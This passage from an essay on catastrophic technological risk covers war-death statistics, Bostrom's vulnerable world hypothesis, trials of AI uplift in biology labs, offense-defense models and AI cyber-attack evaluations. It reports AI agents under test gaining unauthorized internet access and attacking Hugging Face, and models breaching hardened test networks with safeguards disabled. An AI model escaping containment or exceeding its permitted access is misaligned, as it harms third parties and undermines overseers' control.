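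These figures undermine any claim that peace has spread steadily since the Cold War, but they are weaker evidence against the longer decline. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026) reports about 153,000 battle deaths in conflicts involving states, or about two per 100,000 people. The Second World War averaged about 130 battle deaths per 100,000 people a year, according to Spagat and van Weezel's figures. The war in Ukraine easily counts as large by Clauset's definition, but one such war in the two decades after 2003 is no more than the postwar rate would predict.

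### What weapons can do and what people do with them

Technology has clearly made weapons more destructive, but its effect on how much destruction wars cause is much less clear. The largest nuclear bomb ever tested, a Soviet weapon of 1961, released more than three thousand times as much energy as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. Yet the only nuclear weapons used in war are the two that the United States dropped on Japan in August 1945. The later growth of nuclear arsenals would barely show on a graph of war deaths.

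People have also killed on a vast scale with simple weapons. The estimates that Cirillo and Taleb use suggest that China's Three Kingdoms wars, mostly in the third century, killed 19% of the world's population, against about 3% for the Second World War. Such old figures are very uncertain. For example, historians long estimated the deaths in an eighth-century Chinese rebellion from tax censuses, which may have shrunk partly because fewer officials were counting. Even if the 19% figure is right, the Three Kingdoms wars lasted at least sixty years and killed no more than about 0.3% of humanity a year, while the Second World War killed about 0.5% a year. Industrial weapons let states kill faster, but the total death toll also depends on how long a war lasts, how far it spreads, and whether famine and disease follow.

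One explanation for the absence of nuclear war is deterrence, the fear that an attack will bring unbearable retaliation. It fits the behaviour of the United States and the Soviet Union, which armed opposing sides in several wars but never fought each other openly on a large scale. Deterrence doesn't prevent all fighting between nuclear powers, since the UCDP counted a conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025. It also works only while each side believes it can't disarm the other first, and new technology could change that belief.

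Luck also played a part. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, reportedly refused to approve firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. In 1983 another Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. Deterrence and luck are compatible explanations, because deterrence can make nuclear war unlikely in any one year and still leave a risk that adds up over decades.

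The record since 1945 is only a rough guide to the risk of nuclear war. The hazard rate is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year, if none has happened before. If the hazard rate of nuclear war had been 4% every year since 1945, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been only about 4%, so a rate that high is hard to believe. At 1% a year the chance would have been 44%, and at 0.1% it would have been 92%. We can't reliably distinguish between those two lower rates from 81 years without nuclear war, yet the chance of one over the next century would be 63% at 1% a year and 10% at 0.1%.

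The record offers even less evidence of how bad such a war would be. Cirillo and Taleb note that people now have the means to kill everyone, but they had to estimate the risk of the deadliest wars from wars in which nobody used those means on that scale. If nuclear weapons have made great-power wars half as frequent but ten times as deadly, the death counts since 1945 would look much as they do now.

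Governments also had time to adjust to nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their emergency hotline in 1963, eighteen years after Hiroshima and only after a crisis had shown they needed it. If weapons had developed ten times faster and diplomacy had not sped up, the hotline would have come after the equivalent of 180 years of weapons development at the earlier rate.

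## Could small groups come to do enormous harm?

So far, killing millions of people has taken a state, an army or a mass movement. Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, feared that this would soon change. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differ from earlier dangerous technologies because their products can copy themselves. An attacker has to make only one engineered organism or microscopic robot, which can then multiply, so the harm no longer depends on how much the attacker can build.

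Nuclear weapons required rare materials and secret information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to need large facilities. Joy expected the new technologies to require none of these, only knowledge, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies to sell them. Joy had in mind someone like the molecular biologist in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, who releases an engineered disease after his family is murdered. Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, killed three people with bombs over 17 years, and Joy thought the world was lucky that Kaczynski had trained as a mathematician rather than a molecular biologist.

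Joy's three technologies have not developed at the same pace. He thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that could build almost anything from individual molecules, was quite likely within twenty years, but nobody has built one. He also claimed that destructive uses of nanotechnology are far easier to create than constructive ones, but supported this with little more than a comparison to nuclear technology. His fear about biology is better justified today, because living things already copy themselves and biologists already know how to alter them. However, his claim that knowledge alone would be enough to cause harm with biology is doubtful. One can also accept his account of the danger without accepting his remedy, relinquishment.

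### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) generalises the fear by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Once drawn, a ball can't be put back, because people can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom attributes the absence of black balls so far to luck rather than careful policy.

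Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, but in the imagined history a battery, some metal and some glass would have been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, since other physicists would have had the same idea, and explaining why they should keep quiet would have spread it further. A government could have closed physics departments, but researchers abroad would have made the discovery anyway. Sooner or later extortionists, people seeking revenge and people who were merely curious would have destroyed many cities.

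The hypothesis is that technological development, if it continues, will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade.

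Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable:

- "Easy nukes" (Type 1): mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can bring it about.
- "Safe first strike" (Type 2a): powerful states gain strong reasons to use weapons that could devastate civilisation.
- "Worse global warming" (Type 2b): a great many people have reasons to do something slightly harmful, and the combined effect is a catastrophe.
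- "Surprising strangelets" (Type 0): a technology that looks safe has a hidden flaw, so people cause a disaster by using it as intended. The name refers to a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into another form of matter.

Hidden flaws have occurred in practice. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would not contribute.

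Joy mostly fears easy mass destruction, which depends on both how hard a weapon is to make and how much damage each use does. Bostrom compares two weapons that would each take five semi-skilled people a year to make. If the weapon is one small, bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it is a disease that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years. A technology can therefore be hard for almost everyone to use and still be a black ball.

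Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His urn metaphor shows only that a black ball is possible, not that one is likely. Even a black ball would not make disaster certain, because someone could invent affordable protection that ends the vulnerability. He would also accept much stronger policing and global government as a remedy.

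### Counting able and willing people

In a simple model, the expected number of successful attacks a year is the number of people able to attempt one, times the share of them who try that year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds. The figures in this table are illustrations, not estimates.

| People able | Share who try each year | Chance of success | Attacks a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
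|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 10% | 0.00001 | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 10% | 0.01 | about 10% |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 10% | 0.1 | about 63% |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1% | 0.001 | about 1% |

Between the top two rows, the danger rises a thousandfold because a thousand times as many people have the ability, while people are no more violent and weapons no more reliable. This illustrates Joy's argument, which is mainly about the first column.

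People who stress the difficulty of laboratory work dispute how many people are able to do such harm and how likely they are to succeed. Those who hope to improve human motives want to reduce the share who try. Police and defenders mostly try to lower the chance of success or limit the damage that follows. The table does not include that damage.

The share of people who try is very hard to estimate. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If the residual were one in a million and each member tried about once every ten years, about 1 person in 10 million would try each year, which is the rate used in most of the table.

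Airline pilots offer a rough comparison, because their job gives them the means to kill many people. Investigators have concluded that pilots deliberately crashed at least two airliners in the twenty years to 2025, a Mozambican one in 2013 and a Germanwings one in 2015. With about 300,000 pilots, that is roughly one in three million a year. This rate could understate the risk from the wider population, because airlines screen pilots for mental illness, or overstate it, because a suicidal pilot doesn't necessarily want to end civilisation. It does suggest that some people with the means to kill many others would use them, even if they had careers to lose.

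The model also treats everyone as acting alone and choosing independently. People who could not succeed alone can combine their skills, and one widely reported attack could inspire others. But because of training and screening, people capable of an attack may be less likely than the general public to attempt one.

In this model, faster progress is more dangerous only if protection doesn't speed up with it. Suppose the number of people able to attack grows at a steady percentage rate from 1,000 to 1 million, with the other figures as in the first row, and countermeasures that end the danger take ten years to build. If the growth takes thirty years, only about 10,000 people can attack by the time the countermeasures are ready, and the total chance of a successful attack before then is about 0.04%. If the growth takes three years, a million people can attack for the last seven years, and the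 chance is about 7%. But if the countermeasures also arrive ten times sooner, after one year, the chance falls to about 0.004%.

### From knowledge to skill

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, is the standard example of a group with the will to kill on a vast scale. It had thousands of followers, a lot of money and members with scientific training. Bostrom notes that it sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. In 1995 its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Its earlier attempts to spread disease are not known to have killed anyone.

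The case supports Bostrom on motives, because it shows that a large organisation can be willing to commit mass murder. It counts against Joy's claim that knowledge alone is enough, because educated people with money and years to work still fell far short of their goal. But it is one case from the 1990s, and the organisation's members had no AI system to correct their mistakes.

Language models could help if the main obstacle is finding and understanding information. They already do very well on written tests. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks done at a computer. The models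 alone often did better still, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

Laboratory work also requires practical skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study with untrained staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, counts help from AI as real only if it improves a person's practical skills enough to do the work competently. In the largest test of this kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. Both had the internet, and one also had leading language models with their safety filters switched off. The participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance on laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus, in this case a harmless one, from its genetic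 sequence.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. More of the group with models succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), and that group generally got further through the steps of each task. When Hong and colleagues later combined all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

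The trial is good evidence against a large effect from the models of that time, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. The models dated from mid-2025, and the participants were not especially good at using them, so Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

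The result also surprised forecasters. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records to predict the outcome. The median forecast was that 27% of the group with language models would succeed. Virologists were the furthest off, at 40%. The forecasters also estimated the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage. Among those who answered both surveys, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the result.

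Parry and colleagues then asked what the forecasters would think if a later trial found that language models made novices five times as likely to succeed. The forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%, a little more than double the original estimate. In the simple model, the number of attacks would rise fivefold if nothing else changed. Part of the difference may be that the definition of an outbreak includes laboratory accidents, which don't depend on what novices can do.

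Later work attributes the low success rates partly to bad advice from the models. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, says the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and also found frequent incorrect advice. This explanation is less comforting than a lack of hands-on skill alone, because the models of 2026 give more accurate advice. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that laboratory inexperience is itself a weak safeguard, because some misuse would need only basic skills.

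No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models has appeared. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small exercise in which novices wrote plans with one of two models. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and the result was not statistically significant. The company says laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage.

Machines may eventually supply some of the missing skill. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading models matched or exceeded experts on tasks that combine biology with programming, and one model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn ordinary requests into experiments. But people built that laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. Turner also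 points out that the work does not show novices could do anything dangerous with it. Models are also still poor at some parts of research. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests whether they can design their own experiments in simulations of real laboratories, and the best model averaged below 50 out of 100.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that how much AI helps may depend on what a user already knows, and that experts in neighbouring fields could use it to fill gaps in their knowledge. They would be better able than beginners to notice a wrong answer. The number of people able to do enormous harm could therefore grow well before AI can guide someone with no training, and a trial of novices would not detect that growth.

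### Changing people's motives

Some philosophers would reduce the danger by changing what people want. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued for this in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity* (2008) and the book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They start from the claim that harming is easier than helping, because a living body needs many things to go right and a single failure can kill it. Most drivers could kill several people with a car in a few minutes, but few will ever have the chance to save that many.

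Science increases the power both to help and to harm, but Persson and Savulescu think the power to harm matters more, because it could let a very small number of malicious people kill nearly everyone. Drugs or genetic changes that made people cleverer would speed up science and so add to the danger. They conclude that research is urgently needed into moral enhancement, which means strengthening motives such as altruism and the sense of justice. This would be done through education and also through biological methods, if safe and effective ones can be found.

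The asymmetry is convincing for single acts but less clear for total harm and help. Help can spread as harm does, since one team's vaccine can protect people everywhere. The smallpox eradication campaign ended a disease that had killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, more than that century's wars. The asymmetry is strongest for harm that nobody can undo. If humanity died out, no later benefit could make up for it, and Persson and Savulescu worry most about this kind of harm.

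The philosopher John Harris replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that being good requires the freedom to do wrong, so a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would also take away virtue. He also argued that much wrongdoing comes from false beliefs and bad reasoning, which education and greater intelligence can correct. Savulescu and Persson answered that a person strongly moved by justice is no less free than anyone else. They added that even some loss of freedom could be worth it to prevent the worst crimes.

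Elizabeth Fenton, in *The Perils of Failing to Enhance* (2010), objected that moral enhancement would itself require the great scientific progress they fear. She also thought they overstated the risks of cognitive enhancement and undervalued its benefits, which might include the means of survival. Her reply is strong against delaying cognitive enhancement until people are morally better, but weaker against putting more effort into moral enhancement now.

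Bostrom doubts that improving motives would do much about easy mass destruction. If one attacker is enough to devastate civilisation, reducing the number of willing people from a thousand to five hundred barely helps. The number of attackers needed is unknown, and he treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of willing people lowers that number by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the uncertainty covers three to six orders of magnitude, halving removes about 5% to 10% of the risk. In the simple model, halving the share who try halves the expected number of attacks. Both results can be right, because Bostrom is estimating the chance that civilisation is devastated, and with a sufficiently destructive technology, half as many attacks would still be enough to devastate it.

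The transhumanist philosopher Max More was more hopeful about changing human nature. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), his reply to Joy, he proposed using new technology to "debug human nature" by learning how emotions work and removing the destructiveness that evolution has left in people. He meant this for people who choose to refine their own psychology. But someone who wants to kill millions is unlikely to volunteer, and a compulsory programme would face Harris's objection. More also dismissed the danger of genetic engineering as insignificant compared with that of nanotechnology and runaway AI. That judgement looks poor now that most of the practical evidence about small groups comes from biology.

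Greater intelligence would not remove these motives by itself. In a conference talk, Vinge (2005) described his friend Mike Gannis's objection to raising human intelligence with computers or biology. Gannis argued that humans carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" in their brains and would keep it as they became more powerful, while machines designed from scratch might be much less destructive. Vinge called this a valid worry. Whether such machines would be less destructive depends on who designs them and how well the designers succeed, and a peaceful machine could still serve a violent owner.

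Vinge suggested two ways to reduce the danger. He thought governments couldn't ban secret military research on raising intelligence, so they should strongly encourage public research. He also wanted as many people as possible to benefit, because humanity as a whole already has more wisdom than any single person. Spreading the benefits would make it harder for one enhanced person or group to dominate everyone else. But it would also enable more people to cause a catastrophe, so it would reduce the danger from small groups only if the additional people were better at stopping attacks than at carrying them out.

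## Can defence keep pace with attack?

Kurzweil replied to Joy that defences would improve alongside self-copying weapons. His main evidence, in *Promise and Peril* (2000), was the computer virus, a self-copying program that had not existed a few decades earlier. Many people had feared that viruses would become sophisticated enough to destroy the networks they spread through. According to Kurzweil, an "immune system" of protective software had instead kept the damage to "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit of computers and communication links.

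He gave no calculation for that figure. Even if it is right, the damage can grow a hundredfold under a stable ratio if the benefit does too. That may be worthwhile when the damage is lost files and money, but it is harder to accept when the damage is deaths.

Kurzweil expected the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and he thought it strengthened his case. He argued that because they aren't deadly, more people are willing to release them and others are fairly relaxed about stopping them. The response to something that could kill on a large scale, he wrote, would be "vastly more intense".

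The Covid-19 pandemic tested that prediction, whatever the origin of the virus. Governments closed schools and borders, and companies developed vaccines faster than anyone had before. Kurzweil was right that the response would be intense, but it still came late. Mass vaccination began in December 2020, about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. By then the disease had killed more than 1.5 million people, by official counts.

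Software is also easier to defend than people are. Copying a repair costs almost nothing, so one company can send it to millions of computers in a day. The owner of an infected machine can wipe it and restore the files from a backup. Defenders of software had decades of survivable attacks to learn from, but a very deadly disease might not give people that chance.

Some historical evidence supports Kurzweil. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, a forum post, points out that conflict deaths per person have stayed roughly within the range set between 1400 and 1650, despite enormous changes in weapons. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without any visible increase in biological attacks. But such attacks are so rare that the risk could have doubled without anyone noticing. Clauset's work on wars shows that a change in the risk of rare disasters can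 go undetected for a long time.

In remarks in The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003), Kurzweil said that defences would grow along with the dangers, but he didn't think success was automatic, saying "this is a race".

### When both sides get stronger

The offence–defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that writers have also used the term for the incentive to attack, the damage attacks do and the amount each side spends. It questions whether a single verdict on which side has the advantage is very useful. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked the more useful question of how the balance changes when both sides put in more effort. Better tools have much the same effect as extra effort, so their answer is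 directly relevant to a technology explosion.

One of their models covers software flaws that an attacker can use because the defender hasn't found them. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds a share $x$ of them. The attacker finds $100x$ flaws, but the defender has already found and repaired a share $x$ of those, which leaves the attacker with

$$100x(1-x)$$

Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker finds ten and can use nine. If each finds half, the attacker can use 25. If each finds 90%, the attacker can again use only nine. More effort by both sides helps the attacker at first, because two sides that each find a few flaws rarely find the same ones. Once both sides find most of the flaws, the defender has missed few that the attacker can use.

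Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasion. Suppose an army has to guard ten points on a border, each point has room for one division from each side, and a defending force can stop an attacking force twice its size. The defender spreads its troops evenly because it doesn't know where the attack will come, while the attacker concentrates its own. If each side has one division, 0.8 of a division breaks through. With two divisions each, the figure rises to 1.2. With four it falls back to 0.8, and with five nobody gets through.

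They expect the same pattern in other conflicts that meet three conditions: the attacker can exploit gaps at first, full protection works wherever the defender provides it, and the defender can eventually provide it everywhere.

The software model also assumes that no new flaws appear and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. Suppose each side finds 50 of 100 flaws. The attacker can use 25 of them if the discoveries are unrelated, but only ten if the defender has found 80% of the flaws the attacker finds. New flaws help the attacker, so defenders gain a lasting advantage only if they find flaws faster than programmers add them.

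The two sides may not make equal efforts either. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) points out that the favourable result at high levels of effort assumes that companies invest in defence. If attackers find 90% of the flaws and a neglectful company finds 10%, the attackers can use 81% of all the flaws.

### Slow repairs

So far, a flaw has stopped being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. In practice someone has to write a repair and test it, and then every user has to install it. Suppose the defender has repaired only a fraction $p$ of the flaws it knows about when the attacker strikes. The number of usable flaws becomes $100x(1-px)$, with these results:

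| Share of flaws each side finds | All known flaws repaired | 90% repaired | Half repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 17.1 | 49.5 |

If the defender repairs 90% of the flaws it finds, more effort on both sides still eventually favours defence, though less strongly. If it repairs only half, more effort always helps the attacker. The formula peaks at $x = 1/(2p)$, so more effort never starts to favour defence when $p$ is one half or less.

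Real organisations may not be far above that line. In 2025 Verizon reported that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of a set of known flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, taking a median of 32 days. The comparison is rough because those flaws are a narrow group. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and use it against anyone who hasn't installed the update.

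Speed also matters during an attack. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers who must get past several defences before anyone detects them, and finds that small changes in the relative speed of attack and detection greatly change the risk of a breach. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of passing each of ten defences undetected. About one attack in 1,000 would succeed. If faster tools raised the chance to 60%, about one in 165 would succeed, about six times as many.

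Defenders can slow an attacker down, for example by limiting data transfers, locking accounts or requiring a person to approve risky actions. Attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms, so greater speed may help them less than these figures suggest.

### Cyber-attacks in 2026

AI has become much better at attacking computer networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the institute had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, and two models released later exceeded both trends.

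AISI also has models attack simulated company networks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network in six out of ten attempts. AISI then built a much harder network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that those two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the network took five months to design, build and prepare, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

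AI models broke into AISI's hardened cyber range cheaply. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for the newer model, whose median run took about 15 hours.

The test is strong evidence about attack but weak evidence about the balance between attack and defence, because the network had automated protection but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and an important Windows security feature, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that a model could evade a capable security team. However, AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the models'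 results.

The low cost could help defenders too. A company with access to such a model could test its own network for a few hundred dollars, and it knows that network better than an outsider does. But each company would have to run the test and repair what it found. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports the NCSC's advice to deal with flaws "within hours, not days", which is far faster than Verizon's median of 32 days.

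AI developers have tried to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations, including makers of widely used software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. AISI puts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks, a smaller gap than in 2025. Four to seven months is enough time for an organisation that repairs flaws in a month or two, but it does little for one that never repairs them. Government programmes can take much longer. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* says that an AI-powered national defence system planned by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, may take five years to build.

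Chan and colleagues think that defence could keep pace with attack in largely digital fields because AI can speed up both, but they accept that slow human procedures could still hold defenders back. An attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, illustrates this problem. The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing, which had gained access to the internet without permission. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source.

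### Missiles and drones

When defenders can't close every gap, attackers may keep gaining as both sides scale up. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its target. If the enemy launches ten missiles, two get through on average. If it launches 100, an average of 20 get through, which is worse for the ship even though it still fires one interceptor per missile. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that adding interceptors would ever reverse this pattern, because so many would get in one another's way.

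Defensive drones might do better, since they could hover near a target, coordinate closely and stop several attackers in turn. A large enough swarm could cover every approach, and as both sides' forces grew, the defender would eventually gain the advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain.

Their models are based on the number of weapons, but the cost of those weapons also matters in a long war. Common estimates are that the Shahed attack drones Russia uses against Ukraine cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and that an interceptor for the American Patriot system costs about $4 million. If a Shahed costs $35,000, a defender using Patriots spends more than 100 times as much as the attacker, even if every interceptor hits. Ukraine has responded with interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars. If one of these costs $5,000 and hits half the time,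 stopping a Shahed costs about $10,000, which is less than the attacker spent on it.

Cost per hit is only part of the comparison between attack and defence. The defender needs radar, crews and enough interceptors at every likely target, while the attacker can choose one place and send everything there. But an expensive interceptor can be worth firing if it saves a power station.

### Diseases

Biology is the hardest case for Kurzweil's argument. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. Covid-19 shows how little faster design might help. Moderna designed its vaccine in about two days, and most of the eleven-month wait went on testing, approval and manufacturing, so instant design would have saved only about two days.

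Delay is especially harmful because infections multiply. If cases double every week, a ten-week delay in the response means about a thousand times as many infections, unless the disease is already running out of people to infect.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study suggesting that attack already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. The report also warns that AI developed for defence can speed up attack. For example, a model that predicts how a virus might escape a vaccine could help people design a better vaccine, but it could also help them make the virus more dangerous.

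The attacker's advantage may not be permanent. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, another forum post, quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who sees an asymmetry between attack and defence in biology but thinks future technology could shift the balance towards defence. The best candidates for this are protections that people can put in place before an attack, without knowing which disease is coming. Filtered indoor air and good masks work against many airborne diseases, and testing sewage can reveal an outbreak early. However, fitting filters in millions of buildings is slow physical work. Unless AI also brought an industrial explosion, it would speed up this work much less than the design of a virus.

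### A defence against nanomachines

The debate about nanotechnology is still theoretical, because nobody has built either the weapon or the defence. Some people fear that self-copying robots could consume the natural world by using living things as raw material, an outcome often called "grey goo". Kurzweil didn't expect this to happen by accident, since a machine that deadly would take careful engineering, but he thought someone might build one deliberately.

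Kurzweil (2006) argued that the world would need a nanotechnology immune system. He had debated the design with Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, who proposed a defence that could not copy itself. It would detect hostile robots, identify what would destroy them, and have factories mass-produce the antidote. Kurzweil thought this would work at first but that more intelligent robots would eventually defeat it. Defenders would then need protective robots that also copied themselves, as the cells of the human immune system do.

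Joy objected that such a system could turn on the people it protected. Kurzweil replied that autoimmune diseases exist too, and nobody would give up their immune system because of them. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because an autoimmune disease harms only the person who has it, whereas a fault in a single global defence could harm everyone at once.

Any defence would also need enough warning. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) argued that the heat given off by robots that break down living matter would help people detect them. According to the paper's abstract, robots that spread slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to finish breaking it down, while faster ones would run hotter and be easier to detect. He concluded that careful monitoring would give people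 time to respond.

Members of the Extropians' email list discussed the paper within weeks. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, was grateful for some hard numbers but had several concerns, mainly about timing. He thought a global defence would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and that grey goo could have destroyed the world ten times over before anyone finished building the defence. Bradbury (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, disagreed, arguing that existing sensors could detect very small hot spots and that governments could quickly launch infrared telescopes pointed at the Earth.

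Bradbury's reply covers detecting the robots but not destroying them. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, say that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. They use this to argue against relinquishment, which they think would hold back responsible defenders more than anyone else. The effort required also supports Bostrom's fear of a "window of global vulnerability" between the first dangerous robots and a working defence. Faster progress would lengthen that window if it brought the robots years earlier while the defence still had to wait for factories, tests and agreement between governments.

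## Can dangerous technologies be given up, slowed or reordered?

If protection may arrive too late, people could try to prevent a dangerous technology, or at least delay it. Joy thought the only realistic choice was relinquishment, which meant giving up such technologies. He rejected technological shields against self-copying machines and engineered diseases because he thought nobody could build them in time and that developing them would create dangers just as great.

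He wrote of relinquishing "certain" technologies within genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, but never specified exactly which ones. The danger he described extended across all three fields, and his critics took him to mean giving up the fields themselves.

### The argument of 2000

Kurzweil thought the real disagreement was about how much to give up. He argued that no one could cancel nanotechnology like a single project, because it comes from many industries making their products smaller. Banning the whole field, he argued, would only drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise. A ban would also deprive patients of treatments, since the same biology leads to both cures and weapons.

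Kurzweil did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. One example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that engineers should not build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another was a ban on self-copying machines that carry their own copying instructions. In a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, each machine would have to fetch those instructions from a secure central server, so the operator could stop the copying by switching off the server. Kurzweil conceded that this is impossible in biology, because living things carry their own genes.

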